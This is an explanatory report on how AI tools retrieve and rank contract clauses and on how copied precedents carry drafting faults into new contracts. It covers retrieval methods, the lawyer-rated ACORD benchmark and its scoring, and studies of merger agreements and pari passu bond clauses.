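# How reliable AI clause retrieval is in legal drafting, and what poor precedents do to non-expert users

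## How contracts are drafted from earlier clauses, and how AI tools choose them

A commercial contract consists of clauses that each settle one matter between the parties, such as what the seller delivers, when the buyer pays, how either side can leave, or who pays if something goes wrong. Lawyers seldom write these clauses from scratch. They usually copy a clause on the same matter from an earlier contract and adapt it. The earlier clause is called a precedent, which in this report means a model for drafting, though lawyers also use the word for a court decision that binds later courts. AI tools now do much of the searching for precedents, and often the rewriting as well. How well they choose matters most to people who cannot tell a good clause from a bad one, because those people have little to rely on except what the software shows them.

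Lawyers reuse clauses partly to save time. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025), a set of clauses that lawyers rated for testing search tools, cites a survey in which 43% of corporate counsel spent at least half their time on tasks like drafting, editing and negotiating contracts. Lawyers also reuse clauses out of caution, because a wrong word or a missing idea can start a dispute or make a clause invalid, and two sides have at least looked for problems in negotiated wording. However, studies of real contracts have found that copying also carries faults into new contracts.

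Drafters and their tools draw on several kinds of source. Public companies in the United States file many of their important contracts with the securities regulator, whose EDGAR database anyone can search. Most commercial contracts are confidential, so law firms' and companies' own files hold many that EDGAR lacks. Publishers such as Practical Law sell curated templates, and trade bodies issue standard forms. The open web has terms of service and free clause databases. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) took sample clauses of 45 types from such databases to build a search test. A chatbot without search generates clauses from patterns in its training data, so the user has no particular source to look up.

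An AI tool that searches only approved templates still inherits any faults the approvers missed. In LegalSifter's *AI, Contract Drafting, and Gold-Standard Precedents* (2024), the drafting specialist Ken Adams discusses a tool from the law firm Allen & Overy that draws on the firm's own templates. Adams accepts that this avoids the worst case, in which an AI system draws on all of EDGAR and reproduces its faults, but doubts that many "gold-standard" templates exist. In 17 years of teaching, Adams reviewed hundreds of company templates and found plenty to criticise in all but a couple. However, Adams sells competing templates, and much of the criticism concerns clumsy wording, which does not always cost anyone money.

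### From query to signature

The process starts with a query, say "termination for convenience", the lawyers' term for a right to end a contract without giving a reason. A retriever then picks candidates from the collection. The older kind matches words. BM25, a standard formula for this, gives each clause a score by adding up a contribution from every word *w* in the query:

score = Σ IDF(w) × f(w)(k + 1) / [f(w) + k(1 − b + b × L/A)]

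Here f(w) is the number of times the word occurs in the clause, L is the clause's length, A is the average clause length in the collection, and k and b are tuning constants. IDF(w) is a weight that is higher for rare words than for common ones, so "indemnify" counts for much more than "agreement". The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and keeps long clauses from ranking higher merely because they are long.

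Word matching takes little compute, but it fails when the right clause uses different words from the query. For example, the first clause that Wang and colleagues show as a good answer to the termination query lets either party leave "for any reason upon two weeks written notice", but contains neither "termination" nor "convenience". BM25 gives this clause a score near zero unless the software also matches word stems.

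Embeddings are the usual remedy. A model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors converts each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The software computes the clause vectors in advance, then computes one for each query and ranks the clauses by how close their vectors are to it, commonly using the cosine of the angle between them. A search for "for any reason" can then find a clause containing "for convenience". However, the ranking measures similarity in meaning, not the quality of the clause. Two clauses on the same subject that differ by a couple of words will usually have nearly the same vector, even if those words determine who bears a loss.

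A second model, the reranker, then reads the query and each candidate clause together rather than comparing vectors made separately. This is slower, so it runs only on a shortlist; Wang and colleagues used the retriever's top 100. Some rerankers are small models trained for reranking, and others are large language models that grade each clause alone (pointwise ranking) or choose between two at a time (pairwise ranking). A reranker can in principle favour a better-drafted clause over one that is merely relevant, but it cannot recover a clause that the retriever left out.

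Many tools then use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives the top-ranking clauses and the user's instructions and produces a draft. Newer systems add more steps. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026), a survey of the field, describes drafting software that combines separate drafting, validation and compliance agents. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes an industrial system that retrieves similar past revisions, both acceptable and unacceptable, and gives them to a model as examples for judging a new one. Unlike a plain collection of old contracts, the system's archive records whether someone judged each revision acceptable.

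Finally, the user signs the contract, with or without editing the text. The type of tool affects how easily the user can compare clauses before signing. A search tool that lists five clauses lets the user compare them, but a RAG tool may present one finished draft, and a chatbot working from its training data has no list to show. Even lawyers use general chatbots more than specialist legal tools. According to the State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026), 62% of Texas attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Of those who use AI, 63% use ChatGPT and 30% use Westlaw/CoCounsel, the leading specialist product.

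### Four ways to get a bad clause

The most obvious failure is retrieving an irrelevant clause, such as a promise not to poach employees when the user asked for one about customers. Most readers will notice this mistake.

A relevant but weak clause is harder to catch than an irrelevant one because it covers the right subject in the right vocabulary, though it may leave out an exception or measure a sum in the wrong way. Wang and colleagues particularly worry about such clauses because most users of legal search may lack the expertise to rank them, so a tool that presents mediocre clauses as high-quality results can lead users into poor contracts. The argument is plausible, but their experiments tested software, not users.

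A clause can also be well drafted but wrong for the deal or the governing law. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of clauses written by language models, gives the examples of a liability cap that lacks exceptions required by statute and a jurisdiction clause that assumes an inappropriate court. Similarly, three of the five termination clauses in Wang and colleagues' illustration let either party terminate, but the other two give that right only to the customer. A supplier who copies one of those two gives the customer a right to terminate without getting the same right, even though the clause is well drafted.

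Adaptation can also spoil a good clause. Wang and colleagues reproduce a liability clause, written from scratch by a language model, that begins "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary in this Agreement". Those words make the liability cap override everything else in the contract, including the exclusions for fraud and gross negligence a few lines later. A tool that adds the same opening to a sound precedent will create the same problem.

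It can be hard to tell from the finished text alone whether an error came from an unsuitable source or from bad rewriting. In December 2025 Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, loaded data center rules proposed for DeKalb, also in Georgia, into ChatGPT and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. Wilkins (2026), in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT*, recounts that the council passed the result unanimously and that one member praised whoever had put it together. The ordinance reportedly refers to a zoning district that does not exist, according to Cawley (2026), in *Reword this without sound[ing] like we broke the law*. The district may have come from DeKalb's text, which would mean the source did not fit, or ChatGPT may have hallucinated it while rewriting. Although an ordinance is not a contract, Spell used the same drafting method, and the council approved a text that read smoothly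 despite the apparent error.

### A liability cap: "paid" or "paid or payable"

The model-written clause in *ACORD* also has a flawed liability cap, which is the most that one side must pay the other if it breaks the contract. The model capped the seller's liability at the purchase price *paid*. In a note beside the clause, an attorney objects that the buyer may not have paid in full or on time, and points out that the better-rated clauses avoid this problem. They cap liability at the amount "paid or payable", or refer to the sum in the contract's payment section.

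Suppose the price is 100,000, the buyer has paid 10,000, and the seller's breach causes a loss of 80,000. The buyer recovers the smaller of the loss and the cap.

| Wording of the cap | Cap | Buyer recovers | Buyer's uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount "paid" | 10,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| Amount "paid or payable" | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

The full recovery depends on "payable" covering the whole price. If the buyer pays in instalments and a court reads the word as "already due", the cap falls between the amount paid and the full price. One of the well-rated clauses in *ACORD* is narrower still, counting only sums paid or payable in the twelve months before the claim. Under the "paid" wording, the buyer has least protection at the start, before paying much of the price. Withholding payment because the goods are faulty also keeps the cap low.

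The word "paid" saves the seller 70,000, so a lawyer acting for the seller might choose it on purpose and would be doing the job properly. The quality of a clause therefore depends partly on which side the user is on, and a tool that ranks clauses without that information can put the seller's best clause at the top of the buyer's list. Other drafting defects, such as a cross-reference to a section that does not exist, help neither side.

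### The chain of risk

Before a weak clause can bind anyone, it has to pass three points. The tool must show it, the user must adopt it, and it must survive whatever review takes place before signature. The probability of all three is a product:

P(weak clause signed) = P(shown) × P(adopted, if shown) × P(survives review, if shown and adopted)

Suppose, for illustration, that a tool shows a weak clause in 40% of searches and users adopt it half the time. If a specialist then reviews the contract and misses one such clause in ten, the chance that a search leaves a weak clause in the signed contract is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%. If the only reviewer is a business owner who misses eight in ten, the chance is 16% with the same tool. Even a 2% risk per clause adds up over a contract. If there are twenty clauses and the risks are independent, the chance of signing at least one weak clause is about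 33%.

The conditions in the formula matter because a careful user rejects the obviously bad clauses, leaving the subtle ones for review. A reviewer's success rate on an ordinary mix of clauses will therefore overstate how well the reviewer catches these. For the same reason, multiplying a rate from a test with lawyers' queries by one from an experiment with students can't be expected to give a real-world figure. In a RAG tool, the first two steps also partly merge, because the model has already used a source in the draft by the time the user sees it. Signing a contract with a bad clause also doesn't immediately cause a loss, since a bad liability cap, for example, has no effect until someone makes a claim.

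### Who the non-expert users are

A non-expert user is anyone who cannot judge a clause's quality unaided. This includes tenants, freelancers and small-company owners, as well as a divorce lawyer drafting a software licence. An opinion piece in the Law Gazette argues that company founders can rarely assess the risks in template and AI-generated agreements, such as restrictive covenants too wide to enforce. The writer belongs to the legal profession, which loses work to such agreements, but the point about founders is hard to dispute.

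There does not seem to be a current figure for how many people use AI for contracts that is free of vendors' money. The nearest is in *AI adoption in contracting* (2025), a survey of 374 organisations by the non-profit association World Commerce & Contracting (WorldCC), supported by Icertis, which sells contract software. It found that 42% had adopted AI in contracting or were implementing it, up from 30% a year before. Of these, 60% used it to generate terms, or about a quarter of the whole sample. Respondents included procurement staff and contract managers as well as lawyers, and slightly under 20% had received formal training in AI. WorldCC's *AI in contracting 2026* (2026), also produced with Icertis, reports that use still leans towards safer tasks such as summarising. An Icertis press release on the same research puts daily use of AI tools at 47%, but that figure covers any AI tool,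 not drafting in particular.

Independent evidence on the general public's use of AI covers legal problems more broadly than contracts. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports a survey of 3,287 people by researchers at the British charity and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for it. In the conversations they shared, help with drafting was among the most frequent requests, mostly for complaint letters and similar documents, and some people asked for a template to adapt. Contracts do appear in *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), which covers 153 Reddit posts about AI legal help. Of these, 77.1% involved drafting and 21.6% concerned contracts, business or intellectual property, but people who post about their AI use on Reddit are not a representative sample of the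 public.

More worryingly, these users often go without review. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) sorted 1,367 real chatbot conversations with legal content by what the user mainly wanted. In 10.0% it was drafting, typically a request like "Draft a termination clause", and in 1.4% it was a review of an existing document. These shares don't show how common such requests are among chatbot conversations overall, because the sample included only those with legal content. Human review is often missing too. In the JUSTICE survey, 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, against 44.6% of everyone else with a dispute. The Legal Services Board (2026), which oversees legal regulators in England and Wales, reports that around 32% of adults there with a legal problem get no professional help. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026)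 tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and found that chatbots now do more of the work that courts reserve for lawyers and recommend a lawyer less often.

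## Studies of real contracts: how defects spread when clauses are copied

Lawyers were copying bad clauses long before AI tools existed. Researchers have studied this mostly in merger agreements and in the bonds that governments sell to foreign investors, because those contracts are easy to obtain. The deals can be worth billions and both sides have highly paid lawyers, so a weak clause in the final contract has survived far better review than a small business can afford.

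### Tracing merger agreements to their parents

Anderson and Manns (2016), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, collected 12,407 merger agreements filed on EDGAR between 1994 and 2014. They wanted to find the precedent behind each one. Lawyers don't name the precedent in the contract, but copied text keeps odd phrases from its source even after heavy editing, and these can reveal where it came from.

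Anderson and Manns used a program to compute the edit distance between every two agreements, about 77 million pairs. Edit distance is the number of words someone would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. To speed this up, they first removed the 500 most common words, which halved the texts and hardly affected the results. Unrelated agreements had little wording in common, and 99.76% of pairs were less than 25% similar on the shortened texts. Among the remaining pairs, they looked for those with the fewest edits between them, which gave a clear parent for most agreements.

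The method probably misidentifies the source of an agreement occasionally. If 0.24% of pairs pass the threshold, the average agreement passes it with about 30 others, and the closest of these could be another copy of the same source rather than the source itself. Law firms also keep templates on internal systems, which Anderson and Manns could not search.

Lawyers seem to prefer familiar precedents to ones that fit the deal. In 1,488 of 2,791 deals (53%), the buyer's law firm had also represented the buyer in the parent deal. Only 33% of parents came from the same industry, or 28% excluding banks. The median parent was about 14 months old. Anderson and Manns suspect that, under time pressure, a senior lawyer asks a junior for an example from the firm's files and the junior picks one more or less at random. A decent search tool might well choose a better precedent.

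The lawyers then rewrote much of the text. The median number of word edits between an agreement and its parent was 21,866, in documents of about 27,000 words. This somewhat overstates the change, because replacing one word with another counts as two edits, but agreements still typically shared only about half their text with their parents.

Anderson and Manns think much of this rewriting was cosmetic, but they inferred this without sorting the edits into cosmetic and substantive ones, so they have no percentage for it. Their best evidence is that when a buyer returned for another deal, the new agreement usually kept over 70% of the old text. If those lawyers could manage with so few changes, perhaps others could too. But two deals by one buyer may be more alike than deals by different buyers, and every signed text also includes changes that the seller's lawyers negotiated.

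The number of edits is a poor guide to their importance. Thousands of edits might be worth nothing, while changing "paid" to "paid or payable" in a liability cap takes two insertions and was worth 70,000 to the buyer in the earlier example.

The text that lawyers left in matters more for the spread of defects. Anderson and Manns report that drafters inadvertently kept details specific to the earlier deal. Old names and dates are easy to spot, but it is harder to notice a generic-looking term that an earlier lawyer wrote for one particular situation.

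Drafters made little use of a better source when one appeared. The American Bar Association published a model merger agreement in 2011, after more than 15 years of work by hundreds of lawyers. Only one agreement in the dataset is more than 50% similar to it. The data stop in 2014, so drafters had little time to adopt the model. Still, Anderson and Manns have heard of many law firms where busy lawyers kept using the last deal they remembered, even after the firm wrote its own standard forms.

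### Boilerplate that loses its meaning

All this editing can remove faults over time only if the editors understand what they are editing, and *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* (Choi, Gulati and Scott, 2017) gives reasons to doubt that they do. Choi, Gulati and Scott, three law professors, argue that boilerplate, the standard wording that drafters copy from contract to contract, can lose its meaning through repetition.

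First, drafters include a clause because it is on the usual checklist, and no court or industry body has occasion to confirm what it means. After enough years, nobody remembers its meaning. Drafters who don't know the clause's purpose then add phrases and legal jargon to it. Their clients don't object, since they attach no meaning to the clause either. Later drafters copy the altered versions. Eventually someone sues, and a judge has to interpret differences in wording that nobody intended.

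Merger agreements show preliminary signs of the same process. A reply to the black-hole article used the family-tree method on single paragraphs of merger boilerplate and found that the wording of a paragraph's descendants diverged from the original, and from each other, within a few generations. It is harder to establish whether the legal meaning also changed, because two differently worded clauses can have the same legal effect.

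### Pari passu: a clause nobody could explain

The best-documented case is the pari passu clause (Latin for "on equal footing"), which appears in nearly all government bonds sold abroad. In its oldest form, the clause provides that the bonds rank equally with the country's other foreign debt. Ranking matters when a company goes bankrupt, because a court pays its creditors in order of rank. Countries have no such court, so it is not obvious what the clause adds to a government's bonds.

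The lawyers who used the clause didn't know either. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) reports that they speculated someone had copied it from corporate bonds or secured loans, and that they considered it harmless and not worth the cost of deleting. When Gulati and Scott asked lawyers what the clause was for, the answers were unsubstantiated at best, according to *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting* (Adams, 2014).

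The clause turned out to matter when a country couldn't pay its debts. The government then usually offers a restructuring, in which creditors accept less than they are owed. Some creditors, known as holdouts, refuse and demand the full amount. In 2000 a Brussels court accepted a holdout's argument that the pari passu clause entitled it to a share whenever Peru paid its other creditors. The ruling alarmed the bond market, but *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, Gulati and Scott's book on the episode, reports that drafters made no attempt to clarify the clause in over 90% of the contracts that followed.

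Holdouts later used the same argument against Argentina, whose bonds ranked "pari passu in right of payment", a variant of the original wording. NML Capital, a holdout, argued that Argentina could not pay the creditors who had accepted its restructuring without also paying NML proportionately. Suppose a country owes two creditors 100 each, and only one agrees to take 30 instead. If the clause concerns rank alone, the country can pay the 30 and leave the other creditor to sue. On NML's reading, a court can block the 30 until the holdout gets its share. This gives holdouts strong leverage, because a government that can often ignore an order to pay a holdout can't easily ignore one that stops it paying everybody else.

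A New York federal court agreed with NML in December 2011, and the appeals court upheld the decision. Both courts relied heavily on the word "payment", on the usual assumption that parties who choose different words mean different things. Argentina eventually settled for billions of dollars. In 2016 the trial judge said that he had based the order on Argentina's misbehaviour as well as the clause.

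*Variation in Boilerplate* (2017), also by Choi, Gulati and Scott, sorts the clause into four versions and estimates how much each would help holdouts if a court gave weight to its wording.

| Version | What the wording provides | Holdout risk before the ruling | Holdout risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Equally | Bonds rank equally with other debt | Low | Low |
| Rank Equally in Payment | Bonds rank equally "in right of payment" | Medium | High |
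| Pay Equally | Country must also pay its debts "equally and ratably" | High | High |
| Mandatory Law | Any of the above, but subject to the country's own mandatory law | Lowest | Lowest |

The appeals court said governments and lenders were free to write different clauses in future. But meaningful revisions only began to appear in late 2014, almost three years after the first ruling and 14 years after the one in Brussels. In the meantime, governments sold trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected wording.

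Ignorance was only part of the reason the clauses stayed the same. Lawyers told the researchers that buyers distrust unusual wording, so nobody wanted to be the first to change it. A country that changed its new bonds might also seem to admit that its old ones had the meaning it feared. Some lawyers hoped that a higher court would fix the problem. The officials and bankers who arrange a bond have usually moved on by the time a country defaults, so they have little reason to spend time on the problem. In October 2014 the leading lawyers and officials discussed reform at meetings in New York and Washington, and the clauses changed quickly afterward.

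Choi and colleagues used the episode to test whether the variants had been deliberate, examining 691 bond offerings by 90 governments between 2011 and 2016. If the countries had wanted different levels of risk, those with the middle version should have added words to restore it, and the others should have left theirs unchanged. Instead, the market returned to a single version, as one would expect if the differences had been accidents of copying.

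I find this persuasive on the whole, though the test has a weakness.

By then the trade bodies had recommended new wording, and countries may have adopted it because everyone else was, whatever they had meant before. Two of the researchers had also organised one of the October meetings to study why nothing was changing, and they acknowledge that the meeting may have helped cause the change.

### How many faults are still in use

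To test whether the pari passu clause was an isolated case, Scott and colleagues followed a decade of debt crises and noted every piece of odd wording that one side used as leverage in negotiations. They found 17 such "landmines". They then checked 100 government bond contracts from 2020 to 2022, and the average contract contained nine of the 17.

One landmine is in a Zambian bond from 2012. Bonds commonly let a trustee, who is supposed to protect the investors, correct obvious errors without asking them. The Zambian version lets the government itself make these corrections, along with any other change that "in the sole opinion of the Issuer" does the investors no material harm. Read literally, this might let Zambia cut the interest rate it pays. Scott and colleagues think a lawyer on the government's side did this on purpose and that the banks selling the bond were inattentive. Other landmines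 look like mistakes, such as a clause that lets bondholders demand early repayment if the country defaults on any debt, which could include domestic debt that foreign investors don't care about.

The average of nine is not an error rate, because the researchers looked only for wording that had already caused trouble somewhere. They also class at least eight of the 17 landmines as deliberate changes that favour the government. Like the "paid" cap, a clause drafted well for one side is a bad precedent for anyone drafting for the other.

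Scott and colleagues blame the accidental faults on lawyers they call novices. Many are senior partners who know corporate deals well but have never worked on a government default, so they don't see which words will matter. In this report's terms, they are non-expert users. The theory rests partly on interviews with 31 specialists, who had an obvious reason to favor their own kind of expertise, but it fits the finding that mistakes are less common than the deliberate changes and the leftovers from older contracts.

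Faults also last in merger agreements, where clients follow the drafting more closely. In *Are M&A Lawyers Really Better Than Other Transactional Lawyers at Contract Drafting?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the same three professors track the clause that sets which state's law governs a contract. Between 2009 and 2013, prominent lawyers warned that many of these clauses did not cover related claims, such as fraud, and that a few extra words would fix this. Lawyers on private equity mergers responded much faster than bond lawyers, who hardly responded at all. Yet by 2020 only about half of the merger clauses had the fix. The merger agreements also had more useless wording than the bonds, perhaps because lawyers copied it along with the improved clause.

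### What deal lawyers say about copying

Interviews help explain why lawyers who could fix a clause leave it alone. *The Form Knows Best* (Chowdhury, Chudkowski and Gulati, 2025) draws on more than 170 interviews with senior lawyers who work on mergers, government bonds and large corporate loans. Most did not regularly read court decisions and update their contracts to match. They used the form the market expected and tried to close the deal on time. One compared bonds to Mars Bars, saying that buyers want the standard product in a familiar wrapper and that changes to the recipe may only matter "when digestion time comes" (Gulati, *The Form Knows Best (Does it Really?)*, Credit Slips blog, 2025).

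The interviews probably make copying look worse than it is. Ken Adams, a drafting specialist, notes in *The Form Is Copy-and-Pasted, and So Is Everything Else* that they came from research on clauses already known to be problematic, but thinks copying is just as thoughtless in ordinary contracts. Glenn West, an experienced merger lawyer, is more sceptical. *The Form Doesn't Know Anything* (2025), West's reply, argues that merger lawyers keep their comments on the other side's draft to a minimum because of how these negotiations work, not because they worship the form. West also doubts some of the quotes about ignoring court decisions, since many lawyers keep up through blogs and committee meetings, but agrees that lawyers are strongly drawn to the standard form.

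In *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman studied clauses that lawyers do argue about. They interviewed 20 people who work in the market for leveraged loans, which are large loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt. Much of each contract is boilerplate that nobody discusses. The borrower's side names an earlier contract, whose wording fills in everything the parties haven't marked for negotiation. The two sides then negotiate roughly 100 points, mainly by arguing over what recent deals contained.

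One of these points protects the first lenders if the company borrows more later. If the new loan's interest rate is more than, say, 0.25 percentage points above theirs, the company must raise their rate too. A threshold of 0.5 or 0.75 points gives them less protection. Every lender knows this, but nobody can work out what the difference is worth, so it doesn't affect the price of the loan. Instead, the parties ask what is "market", which usually means what was agreed in the last three to five similar deals.

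This makes it easy for a weak clause to spread. A powerful borrower wins an unusual concession, and the next borrower cites it as precedent. One lawyer recalled that two weeks after such a deal, every other deal on the market looked like it. Another complained that banks pick their examples selectively, and that a company in a narrow field may have to contend with terms that a rival's incompetent lawyer accepted. How common a clause is may therefore depend more on who had bargaining power than on whether the clause is good. A search tool that treats popular clauses as good ones could recommend terms that spread only because a powerful party won them first.

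### The case for copying

Lawyers still have reasons to reuse wording. Scott and colleagues accept that doing so for the same type of contract lowers costs and causes few problems. New wording is also risky, because at least three of their 17 landmines are errors that appeared just after lawyers introduced a new clause.

Shared wording also makes disputes more predictable, because once a court has interpreted a standard clause, everyone who uses it has a better idea of what it means. Despite their criticism, Anderson and Manns want more standardisation, with lawyers starting from a common template and changing less of it. They point to the derivatives industry, where one master agreement covers hundreds of trillions of dollars of credit risk. On this view, the problem is caused by copying whichever old deal is most convenient.

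In *Lawyers Pay Attention to Caselaw, Unless They Don't*, Adams objects to the idea that old wording is safe because courts have tested it. Adams argues that a clause usually ends up in court because it was unclear, so drafters would do better to write a clear one. This is a fair point about wording like pari passu, but it is less convincing where a court has settled the meaning and both sides are happy with it, since new wording could cause a dispute.

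These studies did not compare copied contracts with similar ones that lawyers had written from scratch. They can show that particular faults survive copying, but not that copying makes contracts worse overall. Copying might even reduce the total number of faults. Most of the faults also never cause a loss, because most deals never reach a dispute.

### From deal lawyers to AI tools and lay users

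The bond research doesn't directly show that a café owner using a chatbot would keep more bad clauses than top lawyers do. Bond lawyers kept the pari passu clause partly because changing it alone could upset investors or cast doubt on older bonds. A café owner has neither problem and could delete a bad clause from a supply contract immediately, but would first have to realise that it was bad. A court ruling and a hundred articles and blog posts in the *Financial Times* had alerted the bond lawyers to the problem with their clause.

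The effect of AI tools is also hard to predict from this evidence. The main datasets end between 2014 and 2022, before lawyers made much use of generative AI, and they contain finished contracts, not the alternatives that drafters rejected. An AI tool might find a better precedent than a hurried junior lawyer would if it searches beyond the firm's last deal. But it could also spread a weak clause faster than any law firm by ranking that clause first for every user. The outcome depends largely on whether the software can distinguish good clauses from merely relevant ones.

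## A benchmark of clause ranking rated by lawyers

ACORD, the Atticus Clause Retrieval Dataset, is the most direct test of whether software can tell a good clause from a merely relevant one. Many search benchmarks record only whether a text answers the query, but in ACORD lawyers rated clauses from one to five stars, so Wang and colleagues could check whether search tools ranked the better ones first. The best system they tested usually found clauses on the right subject but was much less reliable at filling the top five results with strong ones.

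### How lawyers built the dataset

ACORD has 114 queries, which lawyers wrote to reflect real drafting needs, and 126,662 pairs of a query and a clause. The clauses come from contracts on EDGAR and from the terms of service of selected Fortune 500 companies. They fall into nine categories:

- limitation of liability
- indemnification, where one side promises to cover the other's losses
- affirmative covenants, which are promises to do something
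- restrictive covenants, which are promises not to
- the contract's term
- governing law
- liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a breach
- third-party beneficiaries, meaning outsiders who can enforce the contract
- ownership and licensing of intellectual property

Wang and colleagues chose complex clauses on purpose, so a tool might do better on routine ones, such as a clause about where to send notices.

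The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, describes five labelling steps. Trained annotators first extracted relevant clauses from the contracts. For each query, annotators then located ten relevant clauses and twenty from the same category that did not answer the query. Attorneys scored the results using detailed guidelines, and a panel of legal experts settled disputes. Finally, the team added irrelevant clauses from other categories.

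The Atticus Project, the non-profit behind the dataset, lists twelve attorney annotators on its page *Atticus Clause Retrieval Dataset (ACORD)*. One of them also co-wrote the paper.

The last step accounts for most of the 126,662 pairs, since thirty clauses for each of 114 queries make only 3,420 pairs, under 3% of the total. Nearly all the rest test whether software can tell, say, a liability clause from a governing law clause, which isn't hard. The comparisons that matter for a weak precedent are among the ten or so relevant clauses for each query, or about 1,140 pairs. Rating those is still a lot of work for expensive lawyers, but they are a much smaller test of judgement than the full set of pairs would be if all of them were hard to rate.

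Search benchmarks usually treat any unlabeled text as irrelevant, so a tool loses marks for finding a good text that the annotators overlooked. ACORD labels irrelevant clauses explicitly, which makes this mistake less likely.

Wang and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 21% among the lawyers. Two competent lawyers can differ over whether a missing exception is minor. A lawyer ranking the clauses alone would probably fall short of a perfect score too, so 100% is not a fair target for software. Disagreements between three and four stars matter most, because one of the main measures counts a four-star clause as a success and a three-star clause as a failure. The dataset also includes a file that grades the relevant and same-category clauses on ten levels instead of four. Two clauses that are nearly equal on this finer scale can be counted as a success and a failure.

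### What the stars measure

The Hugging Face page defines the ratings mainly by how much of the query a clause covers.

| Stars | What the clause does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Covers every key aspect of the query |
| 4 | Covers most aspects, with minor omissions |
| 3 | Covers some aspects but lacks key details |
| 2 | Belongs to the right category and may help, but doesn't answer the query |
| 1 | Belongs to a different category |

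The difference between three stars and four therefore depends on how important the missing terms are. Suppose a lawyer asks for a cap on liability with exceptions for fraud, gross negligence and breach of confidentiality. A cap with all three exceptions would get five stars. One that lacked only the confidentiality exception might get four, and one with no exceptions would probably get three. The three-star clause is still recognisably a liability cap, and a business owner could easily take it for a complete one.

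Coverage and drafting quality overlap, because a missing exception is often a drafting defect, but a clause can do well on one and badly on the other. If raters judged coverage alone, a clause could get five stars for including all three exceptions even if it limited liability to the amount "paid", which cost the buyer 70,000 in the earlier example. A short, clear clause that does one job perfectly could get three stars because the query included a second.

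In practice, the lawyers seem to have rated clauses on both fit and quality. The attorney who commented on the word "paid" was objecting to the drafting, and Wang and colleagues treat a low rating as a sign of a low-quality clause. The stars are best read as a blend of the two, though fit is easier to define. A tool that gets better at predicting the stars may have learned to match the parts of a query more thoroughly without learning to spot a poorly chosen word.

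The ratings barely cover some faults, because the lawyers rated each clause against a query rather than the contract it would go into. A clause may refer to "Section 8.2" or use a defined term, and whether either makes sense depends on the new contract. The ratings also can't reflect which side the user is on unless the query specifies it. This is a concern with terms of service, which companies write to protect themselves from their customers.

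ACORD's contracts come from EDGAR, where public companies file them, and from Fortune 500 companies. The EDGAR contracts usually had good lawyers on at least one side, and Fortune 500 companies can afford the same. Because of these sources, ACORD also doesn't show how well a tool would search a small firm's old agreements, or contracts under the laws of India or France.

### Two ways to score a list of results

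Wang and colleagues scored each system with two kinds of measure, and the choice between them changes how good the software looks.

The first is NDCG@5, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top five results. Each clause earns a number of points, called its gain, according to its stars. The gain counts in full for the first result and for less further down the list, since users are more likely to look at the top. Adding up the five discounted gains produces the DCG:

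DCG@5 = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 5

Here gᵢ is the gain of the clause in position i. The divisor is 1 for the first position, about 1.58 for the second and about 2.58 for the fifth, so a clause in fifth place adds about 39% of what it would add to the DCG in first place. Dividing the DCG by the highest DCG possible with the available clauses gives a score between 0 and 1.

Researchers commonly calculate the gain in two ways. ACORD uses linear gains, which run from 0 for one star to 4 for five stars. Exponential gains for the same ratings would be 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15. A five-star clause is worth twice as much as a three-star clause with linear gains and five times as much with exponential gains.

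The second measure is precision@5. For a threshold of four stars, it is the share of the top five results that have at least four. Plain precision would be unfair to a query with only two such clauses, because even a perfect system could score no more than 2 out of 5. Wang and colleagues therefore use a normalised version:

precision@5 = (clauses in the top five that meet the threshold) / min(5, clauses in the pool that meet it)

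Now suppose that the pool for a query holds one five-star clause, one four-star clause and ten three-star clauses, along with plenty of worse ones. The ideal list starts with the five-star clause, then the four-star clause, then three of the three-star clauses. Its linear DCG is

4 + 3/1.585 + 2/2 + 2/2.322 + 2/2.585 ≈ 8.53

If the system instead returns five three-star clauses, the DCG is about 5.90 and the score is 5.90/8.53, or about 0.69. With exponential gains, the score drops to 8.85/23.37, or about 0.38. Precision is zero whether the cutoff is four or five stars, because the system missed both of the good clauses.

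The table compares this list with some others from the same pool.

| Top five results | NDCG@5, linear | NDCG@5, exponential | 4-star precision@5 | 5-star precision@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Five-star clause first, then four three-star | 0.93 | 0.89 | 50% | 100% |
| Four three-star clauses, then the five-star | 0.78 | 0.58 | 50% | 100% |
| Five three-star clauses | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0% | 0% |
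| Five two-star clauses | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |

Linear NDCG gives mediocre results high scores. Even five clauses that don't answer the query at all score 0.35, provided they are in the right category. This is defensible if the user is a lawyer, who can make some use of a clause that nearly fits. For someone who will copy the first plausible clause into a contract, 0.69 is far too high for a list without a single good clause.

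Neither measure shows whether the pool contained any good clauses. If the best available clauses all have three stars, a list of five of them gets a perfect NDCG of 1 because no better list was possible. A company with a poor clause library could therefore get poor clauses even from an excellent search tool.

### How the best system did

The strongest results came from a bi-encoder, which retrieves clauses by comparing embeddings, followed by a large language model that graded each clause separately. The best system scored 79.1% on NDCG@5, 62.1% on 4-star precision@5 and 17.2% on 5-star precision@5.

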